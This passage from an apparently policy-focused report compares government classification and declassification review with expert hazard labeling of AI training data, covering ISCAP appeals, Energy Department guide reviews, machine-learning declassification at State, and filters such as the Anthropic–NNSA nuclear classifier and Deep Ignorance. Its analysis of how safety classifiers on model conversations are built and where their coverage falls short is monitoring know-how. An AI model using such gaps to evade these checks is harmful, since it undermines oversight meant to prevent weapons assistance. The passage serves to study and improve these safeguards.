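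The real numbers are even more lopsided. In fiscal 2016, according to infoDOCKET's *National Archives Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2017), agencies made about 55 million derivative classification decisions. They reviewed 248,413 pages under mandatory declassification review and released 85% of them at least in part. So agencies often change their own labels when asked, but here too requesters chose what to ask for, so the rate may not hold for other classified documents.

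Most requests are never appealed. Agencies processed 4,470 new requests in fiscal 2004 and received 163 new appeals, according to ISOO's *2004 Annual Report*. Agencies have already released much of the easy material before a case reaches the panel, which could lower the panel's reversal rate.

Age matters as much as selection. In fiscal 2024 the panel released a set of documents about American involvement in Laos in 1961 that had all been completely secret. An official who classified them in 1961 may have been right, because information can be dangerous during an operation and harmless 60 years later. The panel decides whether a document needs protection now, and it also applies a stricter test to old records, which a correct marking from 1961 could easily fail. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, permanently valuable records are normally declassified after 25 years unless they contain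 information covered by an approved exemption, and the exemptions are much narrower after 50 years.

Some secrets stay sensitive for decades. In 2026 the panel upheld the classification of a Secret telegram from 1963 because of what it revealed about human intelligence.

The panel could make its results more useful by recording both whether each document needs protection today and whether it met the standard when someone first classified it. The documents would still be an unrepresentative set, but the second answer would separate those classified by mistake from those classified correctly that no longer need protection.

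### Turning one ruling into many corrections

A reversal does more good if agencies apply it to other documents that contain the same information. LLRX complained in 2024 that agencies largely ignored the panel's decisions and that the panel published no real explanation of its reasoning. New appeals therefore kept raising questions the panel had already answered.

The August 2026 rules are meant to fix this by making each decision a precedent and requiring agencies to tell the panel about other pending cases that a new decision to declassify might affect. The panel's staff will also ask agencies to confirm that they have updated their guidance, and ISOO plans to have its inspectors check. It is too early to know whether agencies will comply. LLRX also cautioned that some rulings may depend too closely on one document to be useful elsewhere.

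The published record is also lopsided. According to the National Archives' *NARA and Declassification*, the Archives puts released documents online but posts only a notice when the panel upholds an agency's decision. This is unavoidable because those documents are still secret, but it means readers can study many examples of what the panel thought was safe to release and almost none of what it thought was dangerous.

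### Why insiders seldom challenge

Insiders can notice wrong labels much more easily than historians because they can read the documents. Yet every case the panel decided in its first few years came from a request for mandatory review. In 2019 ISOO still described appeals from insiders as "comparatively rare," even though the panel gives them priority. The panel decided one such appeal in fiscal 2024, the NSA case about portion markings.

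These counts leave out informal questions and challenges that agencies settled themselves. If the radar office corrects the repair manual after a phone call, the system has worked even though the panel never hears about it. But with millions of people holding clearances, it seems unlikely that nearly every wrong marking gets fixed this way.

There is little direct evidence on why so few people challenge markings, but following a marking is easier and carries almost no risk. The supervisor can already read the manual, so a correction mostly helps other people. Filing a challenge takes time, and the official who answers it may be the one who made the original decision. The ban on retaliation covers open punishment, but it offers little protection if a manager quietly decides that the supervisor is difficult.

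Lauren Harper's proposal for the Knight First Amendment Institute would change this by paying employees who bring successful challenges in good faith. Harper also wants financial penalties for the senior leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify. An award would at least compensate employees for their time, and paying only for success should discourage frivolous challenges.

If an agency paid for each corrected document, someone could collect 50 awards for 50 copies of the same mistake, so it should pay once for each mislabeled fact. Awards should also cover secrets wrongly marked Unclassified, because otherwise employees would have a reason to look only for overclassification. Money probably wouldn't persuade employees who are worried about their careers to file a challenge. Letting them file through an inspector general, without giving their names to their managers, might help more.

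### Who would notice a wrong hazard label

If a developer wrongly removes a paper on vaccine design from its training data, probably nobody will complain. The author doesn't know that the paper was in the corpus. A doctor who gets a poor answer from the model can't trace it to one missing document, and the developer has good reasons not to publish a list of what it removed. The experts who label documents are the most likely to notice the mistake, so they should be able to challenge any label or guide topic, get an answer within days, and receive credit when they are right. Authors and scientific societies should be able to object too, at least to the published topics. When an objection succeeds, the developer should recheck every document labeled under the same topic.

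But a developer shouldn't rely on complaints to find its mistakes or estimate how many there are. It could instead have independent experts review a random sample of the removed documents every few months, without seeing the original labels. If the developer removed 100,000 documents and the experts found that 60 out of a sample of 400 were harmless, then about 15% of the removals, or roughly 15,000 documents, were wrong, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. The 60 examples would also show which guide topics led to the wrong removals.

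Missed hazardous documents are so rare that a simple random sample would find few of them. The experts should therefore review a larger share of the documents that the text classifier almost removed, and a smaller random sample of the rest. If the developer samples at random within each group and adjusts for group size, it can still estimate the overall error rate, which the government can't do from its appeals.

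## Revising the guide as circumstances change

A label that is right when an expert applies it can be wrong 20 years later. When the Energy Department wrote its rules on computer programs for simulating nuclear weapons, only weapon designers had computers powerful enough to run them. As the department's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) explains, many research centers had comparable machines by the 1990s, so secrecy about the general methods protected much less.

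Sometimes the label stays the same while the reason for it changes. The department first kept its tritium production secret to hide the idea of boosting, which means using tritium, a form of hydrogen, to strengthen a fission explosion. After it declassified boosting, it kept the quantities secret because they might help another country develop a boosted weapon with fewer tests. By the 1990s there was a third reason. The United States had made no tritium since 1988, and half of any stock decays in about 12 years, so the figures might eventually expose a weakness. A reviewer whose guide recorded only the label would not have known that the reasons had changed.

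Officials can also regret releasing information. In the 1950s the government declassified nearly everything about extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, and later worried that the information could help other countries build weapons.

There are three ways to keep a guide current: give each secret an expiry date, review the guides on a schedule, or reconsider the whole subject from first principles. The department's report helps show where each one works. An expiry date suits a launch date well because a launch date is a human decision that outsiders can't discover by research, and it usually stops mattering after the launch. But skilled researchers anywhere might discover a scientific fact, and nobody knows when, so someone has to keep checking what outsiders have learned.

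### Expiry dates and the 25-year rule

According to ISOO's fiscal 2017 report, officials set 66% of that year's original classification decisions to expire within ten years, up from 30% the year before. The new radar's range, for example, stops being classified on December 1, 2036, without anyone having to act. But the official had to guess that date in advance. If a foreign magazine publishes an accurate measurement in 2030, engineers will go on marking the range Secret for six more years unless someone changes the guide.

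Obama's order adds a backstop called automatic declassification. Classified records of permanent historical value lose their classification at the end of the year in which they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Agencies can exempt specific information in nine categories, but ISCAP, the appeals panel, has to approve the exemptions in advance. The criteria become stricter as the records get older. The table uses the exemptions that ISOO (2026) listed in August:

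| Age of the record | What can stay secret | Agencies and components with approved exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | Specific information in the nine categories | 32 |
| 50 years | Identities of human sources, key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, and other information that ISCAP approves | Most of the 32 |
| 75 years | Only specific information that ISCAP approves again | 7, including the CIA, the Secret Service and the US Mint |

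Even in automatic declassification, agencies first read the records to find anything exempt. In fiscal 2017 they reviewed 83 million pages and declassified 55%. ISOO had given the agencies fairly high scores for their reviewing, so it concluded that reviewers were correctly applying guidance that was too cautious. Many agencies also use pass-fail review, in which one exempt passage can keep a whole document secret.

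Results for fiscal 2022 look worse, though the categories differ. Agencies declassified 18% of about 438 million pages in full and exempted 30%. Most of the rest were neither declassified nor exempted. In the *Annual Report to the President* (2023), ISOO director Mark Bradley recommended ending the current system because it couldn't keep up with paper records, let alone digital ones. The 25-year rule was still in force in August 2026.

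Agencies can also write an exemption into a classification guide, so that it applies to a record from the day someone creates it. In a September notice, ISOO (2025) reminded them that this can keep new records secret for up to 50 years. If the radar office did this for the range, a test report from 2027 might stay secret until 2077. An agency must therefore tell ISCAP of its plan before the panel approves the exemption, get the panel's approval for the plan too, and show that the information is still in active use. Exemptions for human sources and for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction don't need this extra approval. The extra approval is sensible because without it a drafter could decide today that a secret will still matter in 50 years, and nobody would have to review it after 25.

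Restricted Data, the nuclear information that is secret by law from the moment it exists, never expires. The best argument for this is that old weapon designs stay dangerous. A 1940s design is obsolete for the United States but might be just what a country or terrorist group without nuclear weapons needs.

### The Energy Department's review from first principles

In December 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced a review of all the department's classification policies as part of a wider openness program. A smaller internal study had recommended such a review in 1992. According to the Department of Energy's *Appendix A to the Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997), O'Leary's review was the first comprehensive one since 1946, when a committee that included Robert Oppenheimer decided which wartime research to release.

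In February 1995 Under Secretary Charles Curtis asked Albert Narath, president of Sandia National Laboratories, a weapons laboratory, to lead the work. The plan called for about 50 experts in seven groups, each with a senior classification expert. Four groups covered weapon science, weapon design, "weaponization" (turning a nuclear device into a safe and usable weapon), and weapons production and military use. The other three covered nuclear materials, military reactors and security. The groups divided up about 50 headquarters guides, which contained thousands of topics and shaped some 800 local guides.

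Most of the experts came from the department's weapons complex, and all needed clearances because they had to discuss secrets in detail. The department held public meetings, invited written comments, and published a draft for comment in February 1996. Many commenters wanted more information about health, safety and the size of the stockpile, but they generally agreed that critical weapon designs should stay secret.

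The existing policy balanced four aims: national defense, peaceful uses of atomic energy, public safety and American commerce. Narath's group replaced this with one test. Secrecy had to rest on "explainable judgments of identifiable risk to national security" and nothing else. In practice, the group's principles raised questions like these about a topic:

1. Would the information help someone acquire or improve a nuclear weapon, or expose a weakness in American ones?
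2. Can the government still protect it, or are outsiders likely to discover it for themselves?
3. Is it basic science, or does it show how to use that science in a weapon?
4. If it concerns health, safety or the environment, does national security clearly outweigh the public's need to know?

The government had to justify keeping information secret, so nobody had to prove that releasing it would do any good. For weapons information, though, the group advised leaning toward protection. Obama's later order tells officials not to classify information if they have significant doubt about the need to.

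The group recommended declassifying 62 topics and protecting another 137 more strictly. These were a small part of the guides, so most of the boundary stayed where it was. Some of the proposed changes were:

- **Properties of materials.** Data on how materials behave at very high temperatures and pressures would stay secret for the heaviest elements, those with an atomic number above 89. Data on lighter elements would be open, except for data used in weapon calculations. A reviewer could apply most of this rule with a periodic table.
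- **Materials at particular sites.** The fact that a weapons site handled a certain material would generally become open. Keeping this secret had complicated waste disposal and had made many otherwise harmless documents secret.
- **Hazardous materials in weapons.** If the exact quantity was sensitive, the department could publish an upper limit, so that people could still estimate the environmental risk.
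- **The Army's small power reactors.** Everything still secret about this discontinued program would become open.

The Navy's reactor program ran its own review of about 600 topics, using a method that a labeling project could copy. Two laboratories assessed every topic separately, compared their answers, and discussed the differences until they agreed. Headquarters did its own assessment and compared it with theirs. Twenty-one items were recommended for declassification or a lower classification level. The published account doesn't include the number of initial disagreements, which would have been valuable evidence about how consistently experts judge secrets.

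### What came of the recommendations

The group's proposals to change the law mostly failed. It wanted Congress to make nuclear information secret only if the Energy Secretary designated it, and to abolish the confusing category of Formerly Restricted Data, but Congress has done neither. It also wanted the Secretary to be able to reclassify topics that the department had already released, arguing that officials were timid about declassifying because they couldn't reverse a mistake. Congress has since granted only a narrower power, over weapon-design information in Formerly Restricted Data.

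It is less clear what happened to the 62 topics. The department had warned from the start that rewriting the guides would take several years. In August 1997 an advisory panel was still urging it to revise them promptly wherever other agencies had agreed to a release (SEAB 1997). Outsiders can't easily check the results against the original recommendations because the Department of Energy's *Appendix J, Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997), which lists the topics, is classified.

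The review still shows that experts can redraw a boundary for a whole technical subject and explain their reasons in public. But it took about two years instead of the planned 12 months, and the experts' report was only the start of the work, so the process is too slow and expensive to repeat often.

### Government-wide reviews of guides

Obama's order requires something more routine. Every agency that can make original classification decisions must review its guides at least once every five years and report the results to ISOO. Agencies have completed three of these Fundamental Classification Guidance Reviews. The 2012 figures come from the National Coalition for History, and the others from ISOO:

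| | 2012 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies | 25 | 21 | 18 |
| Guides at the start | 3,103 | 2,865 | 2,460 |
| Cancelled or consolidated | 869 (28%) | 754 (26%) | Not comparable |
| Guides at the end | Not given | 2,154 | 2,116 |

Of the 754 guides in 2017, agencies cancelled 221 and merged 533 into others. They also wrote 14 new ones. The total then seems to have risen by about 300 before the 2022 round, which cut it by 344. The lists of agencies differed, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that guides accumulate between reviews.

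Having fewer guides does not necessarily mean less secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) called the second round essentially housekeeping, because agencies mostly cancelled guides for programs that had ended or technology they no longer used. It saw some value in this, since nobody can use a cancelled guide to justify a new secret. It also noted that original classification decisions had fallen to record lows after the first round, but ISOO counted 49% more of them in fiscal 2017 than in 2016.

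The Pentagon's results support the view that reviews are mostly housekeeping. The Pentagon held most of the government's guides in 2022 and cut its total from 2,139 to 1,810, according to the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2022). But it reported only four changes to how long information stays secret, and three of those made the period longer.

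One explanation is that the guides were already sound. Another is that agencies were reviewing themselves, often with the same officials and specialists who had written or used the guides. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The Pentagon answered "yes" when asked whether its guides had each of the required contents. When ISOO checked 66 guides itself that year, it found that 35% did not properly give a classification level for each element of information. Most of those guides came from other departments, so the finding doesn't prove the Pentagon wrong, but it is a good reason not to rely on self-reported answers.

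In the first round, U.S. Transportation Command didn't know it had to do a review. It had no records of one because it was following a Pentagon regulation from 1997, the Federation of American Scientists reported.

The one advantage of self-review is that the people who use a guide know where it fails. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency draws on this knowledge by letting any employee propose a change through its online guide. A working group sends the proposal to the responsible official, and staff can see the decision as soon as the official approves it. The agency also publishes a full new version about every six months. It can therefore correct an entry in weeks or months instead of waiting for the next five-year review.

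The next government-wide round is due by 2027. ISOO had not mentioned it in public notices up to early November 2026, but this may mean little because ISOO started the last round with a memorandum to agencies on December 9, 2021 (ISOO, 2023).

### Versions of a hazard guide

Every hazard label should record which version of the guide the expert used. Otherwise, a developer who finds two similar papers with opposite labels can't tell whether the experts disagreed or the guide changed in between. After each revision, experts should relabel a fixed reference set without seeing the old labels. Suppose the set has 500 documents, and a new entry on a laboratory technique should change the labels of 20. If only 18 of those labels change, but the labels of 12 unrelated documents also change, the new wording may be affecting subjects its drafters never considered. Some of those 12 changes may come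 from the experts' usual inconsistency, so the developer also needs to know how many labels change when the experts relabel the set using the same version.

A five-year schedule would be far too slow. The Pentagon's AI office considered writing one guide for all of the department's AI work but decided that the field was moving too fast. It recommended common principles instead, with more specific guidance for each program. A developer could likewise keep its principles stable and revise individual topics whenever something important changes, such as the publication of a shortcut to a dangerous method, a new vaccine, or a model that is much better at solving laboratory problems. A more capable model might be able to use scattered data that earlier models couldn't, which would make more documents hazardous. Or it might work out a missing step so easily that removing papers about it no longer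 helps.

Revising a guide doesn't change models that have already been trained. If experts decide in March that a group of papers is hazardous, a model trained on them in January still has whatever it learned, and the developer will have to rely on refusals, monitoring and access controls until it trains a replacement. Similarly, papers that experts newly consider harmless can help only the next model. Developers should therefore record which guide version they used to filter each model's training data, so that after a revision they can find the models that need extra safeguards.

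## Training machines to apply sensitivity labels

An up-to-date guide does little good if reviewers don't have time to apply it. The State Department reviews more than 100,000 diplomatic cables (messages between embassies and Washington) for declassification each year, and by 2030 it will have to review more than 650,000 a year, according to Perspectives on History (2023), a magazine for historians. Agencies have therefore begun to train text classifiers on human reviewers' decisions. A trained classifier can label a year's cables in minutes, but it also learns from the reviewers' mistakes.

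### The 1970s cables

An early test of the idea was the 2016 study by Souza and colleagues, who used 981,083 State Department cables from the 1970s. Each cable still had its original label: 368,043 were Unclassified, 280,251 Limited Official Use, 270,477 Confidential and 62,312 Secret. None were Top Secret. The researchers used only information that would have existed before someone sent the cable:

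- the message text, reduced to counts of 15,000 common words;
- the sender and recipient;
- the subject line;
- standard keywords and subject codes that the department assigned to each cable;
- the office responsible for it.

The message text was the most useful for predicting a cable's label. Using only the sender and recipient, the model found 95% of the cables with a label other than Unclassified, but a third of the cables it flagged were Unclassified. Many of the patterns made sense. For example, about 93% of the cables to Washington from one set of arms control negotiators were Secret, compared with less than 1% of cables with the keyword "music" or "meats."

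The best results came from using all the information and combining the predictions of seven algorithms. Souza and colleagues grouped the four labels in four ways, treating secrecy more or less broadly:

| What the text classifier had to find | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything not labeled Unclassified | 87% | 90% | 89% |
| Confidential and Secret cables | 87% | 78% | 84% |
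| Secret cables only | 97% | 62% | 80% |
| Confidential and Secret cables, with Limited Official Use left out of the data | 93% | 92% | 93% |

The first row is the basis for the study's main claim, that algorithms can find 90% of classified cables with less than 11% false positives. The 11% is the share of flagged cables that were Unclassified. The text classifier flagged about 19% of all Unclassified cables, but this didn't lower precision much because 62% of the cables had one of the other three labels. With the same error rates and a collection of one million documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous, a filter would flag 900 hazardous documents and about 190,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.5% of the flagged documents would be hazardous.

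The 97% accuracy in the third row is also less impressive than it looks, because only 6% of the cables were Secret. A program that never chose Secret would have been right about 94% of the time. The text classifier missed 38% of the Secret cables.

The last row shows how much the cables labeled Limited Official Use lowered accuracy. Accuracy was 87% whether the researchers grouped those cables with the Unclassified ones or the classified ones, and rose to 93% when they left them out. They blamed the lack of a clear definition and doubted that any method could learn to recognize the label. The lack of a clear definition is probably part of the explanation, but leaving out almost any middle label would have made the task easier.

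### Cables with the wrong label

Souza and colleagues then looked at the Unclassified cables that the text classifier had been most confident were classified. In hundreds of cases the label was wrong or doubtful:

- The database listed a report on Japan's sensitivity about American inspections of its nuclear facilities as Unclassified, but the text showed that it was originally Confidential.
- A report on what Lebanese Christian leaders said about ceasefire negotiations was Secret when it reached Washington. Someone then sent it on to another post as Unclassified.
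- An informant's account of the kidnapping of the Cypriot president's son was Unclassified, although experts with security clearances thought it would have been highly sensitive at the time.

Other errors came from missing context. One Secret cable confirmed hotel reservations in Egypt for two travelers. Nothing in it sounds sensitive, but the travelers may have been on a sensitive mission. Neither a text classifier nor a person could tell from the cable alone whether they were.

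### How wrong labels limit training and testing

Mistakes in the test labels can hide how good a text classifier is. Suppose people label 1,000 test documents and get 100 wrong at random. A perfect classifier would disagree with those 100 labels and appear to be 90% accurate.

If human labelers and a text classifier each choose correctly between two labels 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the classifier will appear to be 82% accurate when scored against the human labels. The two will agree when both are right (81% of the time) and when both are wrong (1%). A classifier that copied every human label, including the mistakes, would score 100%. Beyond a certain point, a rising score can therefore mean that the classifier is getting better at imitating the labelers' errors.

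The distortion is much worse when hazardous documents are rare. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 documents are hazardous, and the labelers again get one in ten wrong:

| | Labeled hazardous | Labeled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Actually hazardous | 9 | 1 |
| Actually harmless | 99 | 891 |

A perfect text classifier would flag only the 10 documents that are actually hazardous. Nine of those are among the 108 documents labeled hazardous, so its recall would appear to be about 8%, and a developer who believed this figure might abandon the classifier.

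Random labeling errors do less damage in the training set than in the test set, because they partly cancel out during training. A developer that can carefully check only some of the labels should start with the test set.

### Helping reviewers decide

Some researchers want text classifiers to assist reviewers instead of replacing them. McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis (2019), in *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review*, describe how this works for British government documents that are due for release:

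1. A text classifier predicts which documents in a batch are sensitive.
2. A reviewer reads the batch and makes the decisions. For each sensitive document, the reviewer records the kind of sensitivity, the passages it applies to and the reason.
3. The text classifier learns from those decisions before it scores the next batch.

In earlier experiments, the same researchers found that showing reviewers the predictions helped them make accurate decisions more quickly. The quality of the predictions affected both speed and accuracy, so a poor text classifier could make reviewers slower or less accurate. The researchers used 3,801 government documents for their work on the classifier, of which 502 (13%) contained sensitive personal information or sensitive information about international relations.

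*Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (Baron, Sayed and Oard, 2021) describes a similar experiment on American records. The researchers looked for paragraphs covered by the deliberative process privilege, which lets agencies withhold internal advice given before a decision. An attorney labeled about 3,000 paragraphs from the files of two Clinton White House lawyers, Elena Kagan and Cynthia Rice. A second attorney independently labeled 447 of those paragraphs.

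The two attorneys agreed on 83% of the 447 paragraphs, with a kappa of 0.67. Of their 75 disagreements, 69 were paragraphs that only the second attorney considered privileged. Many came from talking points for officials about to speak in public, and courts had disagreed about whether the privilege covers those. The attorneys settled every disagreement through discussion, with the first changing 60 labels and the second changing 15.

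Baron and colleagues then trained several fairly simple text classifiers. The table gives the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. The last column shows the score a program would get by flagging every paragraph.

| Training labels | Test labels | Best F1 | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attorney, Kagan's files | First attorney, other paragraphs in Kagan's files | 70% | 49% |
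| First attorney, Kagan's files | First attorney, Rice's files | 57% | 39% |
| First attorney, Kagan's files | Second attorney, other Kagan files | 78% | 68% |
| Second attorney, Kagan's files | First attorney, other Kagan files | 53% | 48% |

The 70% figure is probably somewhat too high, because paragraphs from the same document could be in both the training set and the test set. The drop to 57% on Rice's files suggests that the text classifier had partly learned to recognize the subjects Kagan worked on, such as drugs and tax proposals, rather than what makes a paragraph privileged.

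The 78% in the third row is close to the limit set by the attorneys' own agreement, an F1 of 81% when the first attorney's labels are treated as predictions of the second's. A better algorithm could therefore have improved the score only slightly, while a rule about talking points would have removed many of the attorneys' disagreements. The methods were also weaker than they appear in the table. When Baron and colleagues left out trivial paragraphs, such as email headers and signatures, flagging everything did at least as well as the methods in the cases they reported where the files or the attorney changed.

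An expert who is good at recognizing sensitive text may still be unable to list the words that identify it. In Kagan's files, a keyword search did worse than the trained methods. The search used twelve words chosen by the first attorney, including "recommendation," "candid" and "option," and found only about a third of the privileged paragraphs. Only one of the twelve, "option," was among the 20 words that most strongly indicated privilege in one of the trained text classifiers.

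### The State Department's cable review

In 2023, the State Department moved from experimenting with machine classification to using it for real decisions. It trained a text classifier on its reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then tested it on cables from 1997. The reviewers' decisions matched 99.29% of the classifier's decisions to declassify and 81.43% of its decisions to withhold. The department deliberately made the classifier err toward withholding, since people would check those decisions anyway.

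It then used the program on 121,536 cables from 1998. Each cable got a score between 0 and 1, as Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*, explain. The program cleared cables that scored close to 0 (0.10 was the cutoff), withheld those that scored close to 1 (0.90), and left the rest to reviewers. The reviewers checked samples of its decisions, and the department retrained the program on the results and ran it again:

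| | First run | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the program | 60% | 91% |
| Withheld by the program | 1% | 1% |
| Left to reviewers | 39% | 8% |
| Reviewers agreed with clearing | 99.9% of 1,587 cables | 99.5% of 2,037 cables |
| Reviewers agreed with withholding | 86.9% of 1,427 cables | 58.1% of 405 cables |

The 58.1% was far below the 85% the department expected. The department investigated and found that the reviewers had misread the declassification guidance. It resolved the problem by going over the policy with them. The text classifier exposed the reviewers' mistake only because it was trained on earlier decisions made without that mistake.

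People reviewed only about 20% of the cables. The department declassified 98% of them, so a program that cleared everything would have been right about 98% of the time. Reviewers disagreed with about 0.5% of the sampled clearances. If that rate held for the roughly 97,000 cables that only the program had decided, it cleared nearly 500 that a reviewer would have withheld, compared with about 2,400 that the department withheld in total. This estimate is rough because it depends on about ten disagreements in the sample, and the reviewers may have been wrong about some of those. But it suggests that the program missed a much larger share of the sensitive cables than "99.5% agreement" implies.

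Federal News Network reported that Eric Stein, a deputy assistant secretary at the State Department, said in October 2023 that the program was 97% as accurate as people and that some of the remaining errors were problems with the data. The program cost about $400,000 to develop. By June 2024 it had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the volume that people had to review by 80%, according to the department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). That appears to be the latest public count. The department still has people check samples, decide uncertain cases and notice when the topics in the cables change.

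Cable review is unusually easy to automate because cables have a consistent format and the program could learn from years of the department's past decisions. Even so, the program had trouble with information belonging to other agencies. Emails and their attachments are much less uniform.

### A separate model for each exemption

The State Department's program gives a score but doesn't identify the rule that makes a cable sensitive. With Defense Department funding, the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) has been developing software that uses a separate model or search for each exemption in a declassification guide. In a demonstration with unclassified documents about the Vietnam War, one search looked for Agent Orange or napalm and another for references to neutral countries. Reviewers could hover over a highlighted passage to see why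 the software had flagged it.

ARLIS would automate only the exemptions that a simple search can handle, for example by matching a list of sensitive words. For the others, the software would gather the surrounding context and a person would decide. The software could also suggest which exemption might apply to cables that the State Department's program leaves undecided.

If an exemption changes, developers can replace one model without retraining the whole system. A reviewer who disagrees with a flag can also tell whether the software misread the text or the rule is too broad. But the method will miss anything that no exemption covers, and rules that depend on context are the hardest to turn into software. The laboratory's briefing on the project gave no error rates. The project was planned to run until June 2026.

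### The Pentagon's pilot

On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools from the Air Force. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that a small deployment is due to start within six months. Feinberg wrote in his memo that outdated procedures cause incorrect classification and keep data from people who need it. The Air Force also mentioned frequent overclassification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages in a notice.

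If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. Even without AI, a shared reference could make classification much more consistent, because two programs would be less likely to give the same fact different levels. Letting software make the original decisions would be a much bigger change, since Obama's order reserves those decisions for authorized officials.

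Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce both overclassification and underclassification. But Wallin also warned that:

- the software could misclassify information faster than people do, and nobody might notice before the military shared it;
- an adversary could get newly shared information from allies with weaker cybersecurity;
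- faster declassification could release harmless pieces that together reveal a secret.

Wallin also questioned how short the pilot seemed. The technology may also be immature. On August 28, the Air Force was still asking companies to demonstrate that they could build such a system, and it gave them a week to reply (IC News, *Air Force posts ACME RFI*). Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) covered the rollout on November 24, but it is too early for results.

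### A text classifier for nuclear risks

The State Department and Pentagon projects use software inside the government. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic faced a different problem. It wanted to detect conversations in which users of its Claude models seek help with nuclear weapons, but the people who knew best what to look for worked for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear stockpile, and much of what they knew was secret. Anthropic also had to protect its users' conversations.

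Anthropic describes how the two organizations worked around this:

1. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment.
2. They wrote a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that allowed them to share it with the company.
3. Anthropic turned the list into a text classifier.
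4. Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, some worrying and some harmless, using examples from the NNSA. No real users' conversations were needed.
5. The NNSA checked whether the text classifier's scores matched the expected labels, and Anthropic refined it.

The test set had more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The text classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

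These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were worrying, which leaves only about 80 harmless prompts if the total was close to 300. With no false alarms on 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%. Worrying conversations are rare in real use, unlike in the test, so even a 1% rate could produce many more false alarms than real cases.

Anthropic found false alarms after it started using the text classifier on some of its traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about those events. Another tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

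Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, considers the project security theater, arguing that the text classifier serves no purpose if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This seems too strong, because a model could still help by gathering and explaining scattered public information, as Howard Morland's article did. But a list that the NNSA can share may leave out the most sensitive indicators. The test prompts also came from the same collaboration as the list, so the results mostly show that the classifier learned the list and can't show that the list covers what a real weapon builder would ask.

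### When automation makes labels more consistent

A text classifier with fixed settings gives identical documents the same label, which human reviewers often fail to do. Whether this consistency is an improvement depends on the labels the classifier learned from. Suppose 100 engineers have each marked a paragraph that gives the new radar's transmitter power but not its antenna size. Such paragraphs are Unclassified under the guide, but 30 engineers marked theirs Secret. A classifier trained on these paragraphs would probably learn the majority's label and get all 100 right. If 70 engineers had marked theirs Secret, it would probably label all 100 Secret, which would be equally consistent but wrong.

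Automation is most useful when people mostly apply a guide correctly and their mistakes are scattered. It makes things worse when most of them share a misreading, when the guide itself is wrong, or when new documents differ from the old ones. Errors can also reinforce themselves. Souza and colleagues suggested that software could select the predicted level by default and require officials who disagreed to override it. If busy officials accept the default without checking, their acceptances become training labels for the next version, so the training data appear to support an early mistake more strongly each time.

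A developer labeling training documents should have experts settle their disagreements about the test set before using it to measure anything. The developer can then use a text classifier to find labels that may be wrong, by sending experts the documents whose labels contradict its most confident predictions. The experts should relabel these without seeing the predictions. The developer should also test the classifier on sources and topics that weren't in the training set, and report recall and precision at a realistic base rate instead of accuracy alone.

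The experts' reasons are worth collecting along with their labels, since separate models for separate guide topics are easier to correct when a topic changes. Anthropic's work with the NNSA suggests that experts with clearances could also contribute by approving shareable criteria and checking artificial examples. The finished text classifier needs protection. McDonald and colleagues warn that someone could use a sensitivity tool to search public archives for documents released by mistake, and a hazard filter could help someone find dangerous papers in the same way.

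## Labeling a training corpus with expert guidance

Souza and colleagues could learn from almost a million cables that officials had already labeled. A developer filtering a pretraining corpus has no such labels and must use a small number of expert judgments to label a great many documents.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered 410 million documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe such a filter in unusual detail. They work at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They wanted to know whether a model that had never read about dangerous biology would stay ignorant when someone later tried to teach it. Their corpus had 409.9 million web documents, plus 89 million documents for a final training stage with a larger share of science. The filter had four steps:

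1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on sensitive subjects, then checked each term for relevance to biological risk. After dropping terms that were also common in general biology papers, the researchers had a blocklist of 6,178.
2. A simple word search looked for these terms in every document. Documents with fewer than two stayed in the training data. This cleared 91.58% of the web documents and left about 34.5 million.
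3. A text classifier gave each remaining document a score between 0 and 1.
4. The filter removed every document that scored above a cutoff.

The word search is crude but takes very little computing, and it left only about one document in twelve for the text classifier to process. Filtering the whole corpus this way added 0.83% to the computing needed for training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that skipped the text classifier and removed every document that matched the blocklist.

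They set the text classifier's cutoff at 0.0105 rather than the more obvious 0.5 because they preferred losing harmless documents to missing hazardous ones. This removed 4.96% of the documents in the final-stage data, compared with 2.02% at 0.5. The labels behind the classifier were the same in both cases, so the lower cutoff alone more than doubled the amount removed.

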